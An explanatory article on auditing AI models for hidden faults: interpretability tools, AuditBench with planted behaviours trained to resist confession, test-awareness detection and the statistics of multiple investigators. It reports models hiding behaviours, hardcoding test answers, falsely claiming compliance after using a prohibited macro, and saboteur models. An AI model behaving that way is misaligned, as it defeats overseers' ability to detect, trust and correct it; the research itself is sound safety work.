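In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used steering to study why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer. Then they gave the model 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each of these and found ten that stood out. Steering too hard makes a model write nonsense, so they limited the strength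 to keep incoherent answers at 10% or less.

The most effective latent, called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o with it raised the share of malicious answers from 0% to 57%. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction suppressed malicious answers. Several other latents concerned sarcasm.

The researchers repaired the model without using any of these latents. They took the version trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its rate of malicious answers from 17.7% to 0.1%.

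### Latent attribution

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning has two weaknesses. The latents that change most are not always the ones that cause the failure, and an investigator often has no similar model without the failure to compare. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, published by OpenAI in December, describe a method that needs only the failing model:

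1. **Collect pairs.** The investigator finds prompts that sometimes lead to good answers and sometimes to bad ones, and samples one of each. These answers are called completions.
2. **Score each latent.** For each completion, the investigator estimates how much each latent, while the model was reading the prompt, contributed to the completion's probability.
3. **Subtract.** The good completion's score is subtracted from the bad one's, and the result is averaged over all pairs.
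4. **Steer.** The investigator steers with the 100 highest-scoring latents, and another AI model grades the new answers.

An exact score for step 2 would require setting a latent to its average value and measuring how much less probable the completion becomes. With about 2 million latents, that would take 2 million runs for every completion. Attribution estimates all the scores from a single calculation of the gradient:

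δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

- d is the latent's direction.
- a is the activation at one token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The second bracket therefore measures how far the activation is above or below average in the latent's direction.
- g is the gradient of the loss on the completion, where a lower loss means a more probable completion. The first bracket gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves in the latent's direction.

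For example, if the first bracket is −0.4 for the bad completion and the second is 2.0, the score is −(−0.4 × 2.0) = 0.8. Setting the latent to its average should then raise the loss on the bad completion by about 0.8. The second bracket is also 2.0 for the good completion, because both completions follow the same prompt. If the first bracket is −0.1 for the good completion, its score is 0.2, so the bad completion's loss should rise by about 0.6 more than the good one's. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, setting the latent to its average should cut the odds of the bad completion over the good one to about e⁻⁰·⁶, or 55%, of what they were.

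The subtraction removes effects that the two completions share, such as those of a latent that makes any answer on the topic more likely. If the latent had the same gradient but an average activation, the second bracket would make its score zero. Strengthening it could produce bad answers, but it would not have contributed to this one.

The method averages the scores over all tokens in the prompt. It works well only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the average. For example, a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, has a value of 0.998 and a slope of about 0.0025 at an input of 6. The estimated change from moving the input to 0 is therefore 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, but the true change is 0.498, more than 30 times as large. Integrated gradients can reduce this error but takes more computation.

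### One latent behind two failures

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the first, which had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly malicious. For many of the top latents, the logit lens produced words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". They collected 148 pairs from the second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, a failure similar to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

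In both cases, the top 100 latents included more that could strengthen or weaken the failure than the 100 the researchers chose by comparing two models, and steering them had a larger average effect.

Steering a healthy model with the same latent increased malicious answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, in both cases more than any other latent the researchers tried. They called it the "provocative" latent because it was most active on heated political writing and the answers it produced were aggressive and often violent in tone. It is surprising that one latent can produce both failures, since flattery and malice look so different.

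The steering results support the attribution scores because they come from new answers. They show that the latent can cause both failures, but it may not be the main reason the two models failed in ordinary use, since steering a model strongly towards outrage might produce many kinds of bad answer.

The method also starts from a failure that someone has noticed and can reproduce. In the first case, the researchers already knew the fault was in the health data. In the second, they do not report what part of the training caused the failure. A developer could use the latent to search the training data for suspicious examples, as Kowal and colleagues did with a direction for malice.

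### Tools that describe activations in words

Latents still need interpreting, so some newer tools describe an activation directly in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take an activation as input and answer questions about it, such as what language the text is in. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers, and a question can suggest the answer the investigator expects.

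The same researchers introduced natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation without being asked a question about it. Each has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the estimate. After training, this error was 20% to 40% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average activation.

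This training does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude to keep the text readable. The descriptions usually have the right theme but often contain invented details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true. The tool generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

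### AuditBench

In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared such tools with black-box methods on planted faults. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model showed the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training. This gave 56 models (14 behaviours × 2 planting methods × 2 strengths of training). After the stronger training, the models confessed in only 1% to 2% of tests, according to a summary of the work by Sheshadri and colleagues.

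The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper: the model continues a text that is not a chat | 58.0% |
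| User sampling with a helper: the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper: the investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. It made a large difference, but mainly on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. On those models, text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time after the weaker training against confessing and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained with conversations. A model asked to continue a text probably reproduces the kind of documents it learned from, so this tool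 might do worse on a real fault that no training document describes.

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their effect also depended on how the models were trained. On models trained with documents and the weaker defence against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, although steering towards honesty lowered it by 11 points. On models trained with conversations and the weaker defence, they made almost no difference. With the stronger defence, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained models.

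White-box tools helped a great deal in some cases. One of the easier models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific laws. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed latents about AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs, so the investigator didn't need access to the model's internals. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. User sampling revealed that fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

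### Why useful evidence did not help the investigator

Some tools produced clear evidence of the planted behaviour, but the investigator still missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

- **The investigator used tools too little or badly.** In two thirds of the runs with text completion but no helper, it never tried the tool. When it could prefill an answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.
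- **Some tools distracted it.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When it read summaries from Petri, it questioned the model only about a third as often.
- **It drew the wrong conclusion.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator only asked general questions about puzzles and code.

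A more capable investigator might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. For now, developers should judge a tool by how much it helps the investigator, as well as by its output.

### A test on behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested three activation-reading tools on naturally occurring behaviours collected by CHIVE. A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also query a tool up to five times. It could not run the edit or steer the model being studied, because doing so would have revealed or nearly revealed the answer.

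The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
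| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's performance, and two made it considerably worse. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of queries didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool.

Karvonen and colleagues then examined the descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder. For 479 claims, the edit changed the behaviour, so there was a causal link to report. Only three of these links (0.6%) appeared in the descriptions, which usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them.

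The descriptions did contain weaker clues, which appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But the conversation already gave the predictor nearly all the same information, and adding the clues raised the score by only 0.001.

The tool sometimes helped. For example, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was distinguishing between models that write text and models that don't. The predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma that a chatbot has to write replies would not change the recommendation.

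In another case, the tool's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor thought Gemma had chosen the name because xQc is famous, and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, the predictor had noticed the default and leaned towards the right answer.

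### Why planted faults may be easier to read

Earlier tests had found that the same kinds of tools helped with planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual concepts in a model's activations. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of the answer but absent from the prompt. The cause of a naturally occurring failure, however, is often in the prompt. Gemma's activations will represent the names `max` and `min` whether or not those names cause the error, so finding them there is little evidence that they do.

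The two kinds of test also differ in what the participant knows at the start. In AuditBench, the investigator doesn't know what the model does wrong. In the test with CHIVE, the predictor knows the behaviour and the suspected cause, and has to judge whether they are connected. A tool might be good at suggesting where to look but bad at confirming a cause.

The test with CHIVE also favours the conversation-only predictor, because it includes only behaviours that depend on an edit to the prompt. Anyone with access to the model could test these by making the edit. Interpretability tools are most needed when no such experiment is possible, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. The tools might still help there, but their failure on questions with checkable answers is a reason for caution.

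It is not clear whether better tools would solve the problem. The causal link may be present in the activations even though current tools don't reveal it. Or it may be visible only in the weights, or in how one layer affects the next.

### Faults that internals helped to locate

The evidence for reading activations comes largely from Anthropic's work with models it was preparing to release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural-language autoencoder to describe the model's activations on one of these prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the first obvious clue, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language long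 before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned others.

This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples in the data. The tool helped them locate a fault in a production model's training data. But the failure was already visible, and Claude models that read only a description of it often guessed the same cause.

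The same researchers tested the tool on a planted fault. They gave an AI investigator a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases of reward models, which led to dozens of odd behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The investigator had to find the common cause without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

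That is a clear improvement, although the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool also raised the success rate when the investigator could search all the training data, because the investigator then looked mainly at the later stages of training. It did not help when the investigator could search only the pretraining data, where a search for "reward model" often found documents describing the biases almost immediately.

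### Failures that behavioural tests missed

The strongest evidence that a model's internal activations can reveal something a behavioural test misses comes from the toxic-persona latent, because Wang and colleagues knew how much bad data each model had seen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the latent became substantially more active, but the models still scored 0% on the test for malicious answers. The test first showed clear misalignment when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the coding examples were bad.

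The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and scored 0% on the same test. Other behavioural tests showed that this model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The latent therefore indicated a real fault that the main test missed but a broader set of behavioural tests could find.

Wang and colleagues chose the toxic-persona latent by studying models they already knew to be malicious. An investigator who didn't already know of a failure would have to recognise it among many others. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, this one was still in the top 100 out of 2.1 million, so someone reading the top of the list might have noticed it.

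The best-supported finding about released models is that they sometimes appear to recognise a test without mentioning it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to take destructive actions while coding. It never wrote that it might be in a test, but Anthropic found signs that it suspected this in the autoencoder's descriptions in 16% of cases. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and less than 1% in conversations with real users.

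The researchers read descriptions of 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any one description mentioned a test. A false-alarm rate of 0.35% per description would be enough to flag 16% of transcripts, but it would flag about as many real conversations, so the comparison with real users is important. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the flagging rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction.

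The tool also misses some cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the tool found fewer signs of awareness than the model's written reasoning contained, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

Internal activations can also suggest a motive for behavior that is visible in the output. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task whose instructions prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which its written reasoning never mentioned. Searching the script for macros would have caught the violation, but it would not have shown whether the false statement was deliberate. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, similarly reports that the model's internals indicated awareness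 that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

A developer would repair a deliberate violation differently from an accidental one, so a reading of this kind could be useful even after the failure is known. But it is hard to verify, because nobody can check a model's motive against the original text as they can an invented detail. The signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 are a warning about its test results, but for the same reason they do not show how differently it would have behaved if it had taken the tests for real work.

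## How the chance of finding a fault grows with the number of investigators

In AuditBench, an AI investigator that could only chat with a model usually failed to find the planted behaviour. A developer without a better tool can run the investigator several times or ask more people to look. Software engineers have long argued about how much this helps.

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known claim in *Release Early, Release Often*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He had studied how Linus Torvalds built the Linux operating system with volunteers on the internet. His more careful version is that if enough people test and develop a program, almost every problem will soon be characterised by somebody, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who fixes a problem is usually not the one who first characterises it, and that finding it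 is the bigger challenge. The goblin investigation followed this pattern, since users complained about the model's manner and OpenAI's staff later located the reward behind it.

Raymond argues that more users put a program to more kinds of use, and that each developer brings different habits and tools, so a bug that baffles one may be easy for another. Debuggers also hardly need to talk to each other, only to whoever coordinates the work. If every pair had to talk, there would be 45 pairs among ten people and 4,950 among 100.

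Raymond's evidence is that Linux worked. If the claim were false, a system this complex, with so many contributors, should have collapsed. But Raymond also says that the contributors were unusually motivated and able, which could explain much of the success. A 2006 article from Microsoft adds that not everyone who can inspect code does, so only people who actually inspect it count as investigators.

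### The formula for independent investigators

Suppose each investigator has a probability p of finding a particular fault, and one person's success or failure has no bearing on another's. One investigator misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n investigators all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to 11 studies of user interfaces. In five, researchers watched people use a program, and in the other six, evaluators inspected the design. The average p was 0.31, so one person would find 31% of the problems, two would find 52% and five would find 84%. But p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 between studies, so five people would find between 47% and 99% of the problems, depending on the study.

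When researchers watch users, p depends on whether the user runs into the problem and whether the researcher recognises it. If 60% of users run into a problem and the researcher recognises it half the time, p is 0.3. More users do not help if the researcher never counts the behaviour as a problem, as happened with the flattery in OpenAI's A/B tests.

Nielsen and Landauer also use the overlap between people's findings to estimate how many problems remain. If one person finds F₁ problems on average and a pair finds F₂ different ones, then:

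p ≈ 2 − F₂/F₁ and N ≈ F₁/p

N is the total number of faults, and p is the chance that one investigator finds a given fault. If one investigator finds 10 faults on average and a pair finds 16, p is 0.4 and N is 25, so a pair misses about nine faults.

### Faults that are hard for almost everyone

The formula is inaccurate when some faults are much harder to find than others. Suppose half the faults have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0.02. The average is 0.31, but extra investigators mostly find the easy faults again.

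| Investigators | Faults found if p is always 0.31 | Faults found if half have p = 0.6 and half p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 44% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |
| 10 | 98% | 59% |
| 15 | more than 99% | 63% |
| 80 | almost 100% | 90% |

The estimate of how many faults remain is also wrong. With 100 faults of these two kinds, one investigator finds 31 on average and a pair finds 44. The equations then give a total of about 53, which leaves out most of the hard faults.

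Nielsen and Landauer knew that problems differ in difficulty, but argued that one rate could still describe them all, because independent streams of discoveries add up to a single stream. That is true of the total number of discoveries, including repeats, but not of the number of different problems found. Their curves fitted the data well, but that is weak evidence about the problems nobody found. In one test, 15 people using a set of office programs revealed 145 problems, and the fitted formula predicted only 21 more, even though 76 of the 145 had appeared with only one user.

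Most debuggers are looking for a single fault, and the same arithmetic applies when they do not know how hard it is to find. If the fault is equally likely to be easy or hard, five investigators have a 54% chance of finding it. If all five fail, the fault is almost certainly hard, and a sixth similar investigator has less than a 3% chance of finding it. Changing the method then makes more sense than adding another person who works the same way.

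### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart and colleagues, 2016) examines Raymond's claim, quoted in the title, using data from 35 such programmes. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs found. However, each researcher's chance of finding another bug fell quickly, and discoveries slowed after a programme's launch. These results favour attracting a large and varied group over relying on a few people to keep searching.

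An exponent above 1 can be consistent with the formula, in which each investigator adds less than the one before, because the formula describes a fixed set of faults and the programmes cover different amounts of software. A company with more software has more flaws to find and probably attracts more researchers. The number of flaws found could therefore rise with the number of researchers even if each extra researcher added little to the search of any one product.

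Repeated reports of the same flaw are better evidence of how hard it is to find. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied about 31,000 valid reports on the browsers Firefox and Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome). A second person independently reported 4% to 12% of the flaws, depending on the browser and the type of release. Developers patched a fifth of the flaws within five days, and the rates of repeat reports would have been higher if they had left the flaws unfixed.

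Second reports of a flaw were most common in the first few days after the first report, then continued at a low rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited pool of flaws is easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. This resembles the mixture of easy and hard faults in the table.

Employees and outsiders also found different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, employees most often reported code that accessed memory outside the block it was meant to use, while outsiders most often reported code that used a pointer after it had expired. Having outsiders does not remove every blind spot, though. In Firefox, they rarely reported flaws in the component that attackers exploited most often, although this comparison rests on only 18 exploited flaws.

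### Investigators who miss the same things

The formula also assumes that investigators succeed and fail independently. People with the same training and tools tend to miss the same faults, and copies of one AI model may do so even more often. If five investigators with p = 0.31 always found and missed the same faults, together they would find 31% of the faults, the same share as one working alone.

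Adding one person who works differently can raise the chance of finding a fault more than adding several similar people. Suppose ten engineers who specialise in serving code are looking for a fault in the training data. Each has a 2% chance of finding it, and together they have an 18% chance. If a data specialist with a 30% chance replaces one of them, the group's chance rises to 42%.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) compared repeating a search with using different models, on 95 security flaws from eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Ten small or inexpensive AI models searched for each flaw in four separate passes. The models were told which files to examine but not what was wrong with them. A larger model then judged whether any of their reports identified the right code, cause, conditions and effect.

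Four passes of the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one pass from each of the four leading models found 68 on average. The gain of three flaws is small, and the researchers chose this group after seeing the results. But the other three models were weaker than luna, finding 62, 58 and 56 flaws with four passes each. The four models averaged about 60 when each worked alone, about eight fewer than the mixed group found. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, about half the $128 that luna's four passes cost.

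In the main setup, in which each model first summarized the code's security, the forty passes by all ten models together found 84 flaws and missed 11. Nine of the missed flaws were in projects written in C. Simecek and colleagues suspect that the evidence for these flaws often lies outside the files the models were reading. All the models also used the same instructions and review procedure, which may have made their results more alike.

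The researchers work for AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding security flaws. AISLE's own AI system originally found all 95 flaws in the benchmark, so it contains only flaws that an AI system can find. The models would probably find a smaller share of all the flaws in these projects.

Different models can miss the same faults when they are given the same instructions. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, had agents based on two models repeatedly audit git2, a library that lets programs written in Rust use C code. Some of its functions are safe only under conditions that their documentation has to state. Without a specific instruction to check those conditions, neither model found any undocumented condition that was not already public, but both examined the conditions once the instructions mentioned them.

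With full instructions, three audits by one model found 25 defects that were not yet public, and three by the other found 26, with 18 in common. If the two models had searched independently, this overlap could be used to estimate the total. The second model found 18 of the first model's 25 defects, or 72%, so its 26 should be about 72% of all the defects, which gives a total of 36. But the whole study, including audits with less guidance, found 51. A large overlap between two investigators therefore doesn't show that they have found nearly everything, because they may be looking in the same places.

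### Reading the same code eight times

A developer with only one AI model can still gain from running it repeatedly, because its answers vary. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured this gain on short Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these programs, 110 were faulty, passing the visible tests but failing hidden ones, and 150 were correct. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 terra, saw each program with its task description and visible tests.

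On average, one reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. With eight readings, 30.0% of the programs were flagged at least once, which is half of what the formula predicts. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points.

A second experiment by Dong, on code for scientific problems, shows the same gap, as does HoF-Bench. Simecek and colleagues report that four passes found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one pass did, so a single pass of GPT-5.6 luna must have found at least about 45 of the 95.

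| Search | Found in one reading | Prediction for repeated readings | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, general code | 10.7% | 60% after eight | 30.0% |
| Dong, scientific code | 61.7% | more than 99% after eight | 72.8% |
| Simecek and colleagues, GPT-5.6 luna | at least about 47% | at least about 92% after four | 68% |

Many of the missed faults were not really visible in the code. In the first experiment, three groups of models missed the fault in 57 of the 110 faulty programs on every reading. Two AI raters later judged that the task description did not specify the correct output in 44 of those 57 cases. One rater was the agent that ran the study, so this is not independent evidence, but it fits the earlier point that a failure can come from an inadequate specification. Someone who knows what the program is for might resolve such a case faster than ten more reviewers.

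A better instruction can also help more than another reading. Dong added one sentence asking the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover. In a single reading, the reviewer then flagged 25 of the 56 faulty programs, up from 10. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that could be due to chance.

A good tool can make an even larger difference. For the AuditBench model that was sceptical about AI regulation, matching the success rate of one run with an activation oracle would take 33 independent chat runs.

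### False leads and duplicates

Each new investigator also produces false leads. Suppose a system has 20 faults, and each investigator finds 31% of them but reports three things that are not faults. The first investigator finds 6.2 faults on average. The fifth adds 1.4 new ones and the tenth adds 0.2, but each still adds three false leads if investigators' false leads do not overlap.

In Dong's experiment with scientific code, going from one reading to eight raised the share of faulty programs flagged from 61.7% to 72.8%, but also raised the share of correct programs flagged from 19.8% to 36.0%. At these rates, in a collection of 1,000 programs of which 50 are faulty, the extra readings would flag about six more faulty programs and 154 more correct ones. Some of the flags on programs counted as correct may be justified, because the benchmark's instructions and tests contain errors.

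Using a variety of reviewers also increases false alarms. In the experiment with general code, Dong pooled 20 readings from three groups of models. The pooled readings flagged 48.2% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones, compared with 30.0% and 16.0% for eight readings by the original reviewer.

A developer who followed up only the leads that two investigators report could have fewer false leads to check, but would miss many real faults that are hard to find. In the study by Momeu and Sen, 15 of the 51 new defects appeared in only one audit. Agreement is also weak confirmation when the investigators have the same training and tools, because they may share the same mistaken idea.

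When many investigators search for faults, duplicate findings can be a larger problem than false ones. The audits of git2 produced 838 findings, and the AI judge rated only one of them false. Agents could often demonstrate a defect by writing a short program that triggered it. But the findings described only 86 different defects, an average of almost ten findings for each. Duplicates also made up 15% of the valid Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox ones.

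The right number of investigators depends on what a fault costs and how much work it takes to check a lead. For a medium-sized software project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that the ratio of benefits to costs was highest with four evaluations, but that each further one, up to the sixteenth, still saved more than it cost. These estimates rely on the simple formula, so they probably overstate the benefit of later evaluations when many problems are hard to find.

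### Pooling investigations of a trained model

All these results concern interfaces or code. There is much less evidence about faults that a model acquired in training. Much of it comes from exercises with planted faults, such as the one in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which teams of researchers looked for a model's hidden goal.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same exercise to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Their social media summary reports only the 42% figure, which is for the pooled system rather than a single agent.

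According to the formula, at least one of four independent agents, each with a 13% success rate, would succeed 43% of the time. Pooling many agents therefore did no better than four independent agents could have, if someone had recognised the right answer. The agents may have fixated on the same wrong ideas, or the final stage may have passed over some correct answers. The result is also uncertain because the researchers used this exercise both to develop the agent and to test it.

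Anthropic also built an agent that searches more broadly by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but produced many possibly concerning transcripts that a person had to review.

Combining different kinds of investigator worked well in a later test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. An automated auditor alone identified one saboteur. A person working with it identified all three and did not accuse either harmless model. The test was small, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

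The arithmetic of hard faults and shared blind spots applies to trained models as much as to code, because it depends only on which investigators find which faults. The percentages do not apply to trained models, because HoF-Bench told the investigating models which files to read, whereas someone debugging a trained model may not know whether to suspect the data, the reward or the prompt. Leads can also take much longer to check. A programmer can often confirm a flaw with a short test, but a developer may have to retrain a model to confirm that a particular reward caused its behaviour. Each false lead then takes longer to rule out, so fewer of them are enough to cancel out the benefit of another investigator.

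The chance of finding a fault also depends on what evidence investigators can access. Millions of people could notice the goblins in ChatGPT's answers, and having more users raised the chance that somebody would. But none of them could compare the scores that OpenAI's reward gave to answers with and without goblins. For anyone who lacks the evidence to confirm a fault, p is close to zero, so the formula gives a low chance even for a very large crowd. To locate such a fault, a developer would gain more from letting one more person examine the rewards and training data than from recruiting a thousand who can only chat with the model.

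## What users and outsiders add to a diagnosis

People outside a development team often see failures that the team has missed, but they can rarely examine the data, reward or code where the fault lies. They include users, experts in the system's subject, and researchers who test other companies' products. The table compares what they and the company's engineers can do at each step of debugging.

| Step | Users | Subject experts | Outside researchers | The company's engineers |
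|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | See answers in real use | Recognise errors that sound right to others | Test many inputs systematically | Watch scores, logs and complaints |
| Reproduce | Save the conversation and try again | Write similar cases that should also fail | Repeat requests with known settings, if the product allows it | Restore the version, prompt and serving conditions |
| Locate | Change a detail of the input | Judge whether a suspected cause makes sense | Run controlled edits, and read activations if the weights are public | Compare servers and versions, and search data and rewards |
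| Repair | Reword the request | Supply correct answers | Test fixes on open-weight models | Change the faulty part |
| Verify | Retry the original case | Judge the new answers | Measure the failure rate independently | Compare failure rates before and after |

### Failures that everyday users found

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people investigated possible bias or other harm in systems they used, and studies four closely. In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of two people, and the site's cropping algorithm showed only the one with lighter skin in the preview. The user swapped their positions and got the same result. Others then put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the color of their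 ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, explained the result, but the preview still showed McConnell after users swapped the ties.

People with no access to the code made these counterfactual edits. The edits ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for the McConnell result, but could not show how the algorithm had learned its preference. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it.

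Users of the travel site Booking.com came closer to finding a cause. Unhappy guests gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question, and the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They tried other combinations and confirmed that no score could fall below 2.5. Their finding received little publicity, but Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.

Small businesses had much more trouble proving their claim that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared their reviews before and after Yelp's sales calls, but they could not see the filter or control which reviews it received. Some users thought the filter was removing reviews from accounts that looked fake. The resulting lawsuits drew heavy publicity but failed for lack of scientific evidence.

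Public attention is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In January 2019, Twitter's algorithm cropped two women's heads out of a picture but kept two men's, and hardly anyone joined in testing it. Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so their collection shows that users can find failures, but not how many they miss.

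People also find failures when researchers ask them to look. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022), 23 people looked for harmful behaviour in Google Images and then kept a diary for 14 days. They submitted 160 reports with evidence. Their own experience of bias strongly influenced where they looked, and group discussions helped them interpret what they found. Participants earned $5 per report, up to $30 each, so at least 22 of the 160 reports were unpaid.

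### How users divide the work

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analysed 17,984 tweets about four systems: Twitter's image cropping; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that exposed offensive labels in a dataset; Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as old paintings; and the Apple Card, which users accused of giving women lower credit limits. They sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a program to sort the rest.

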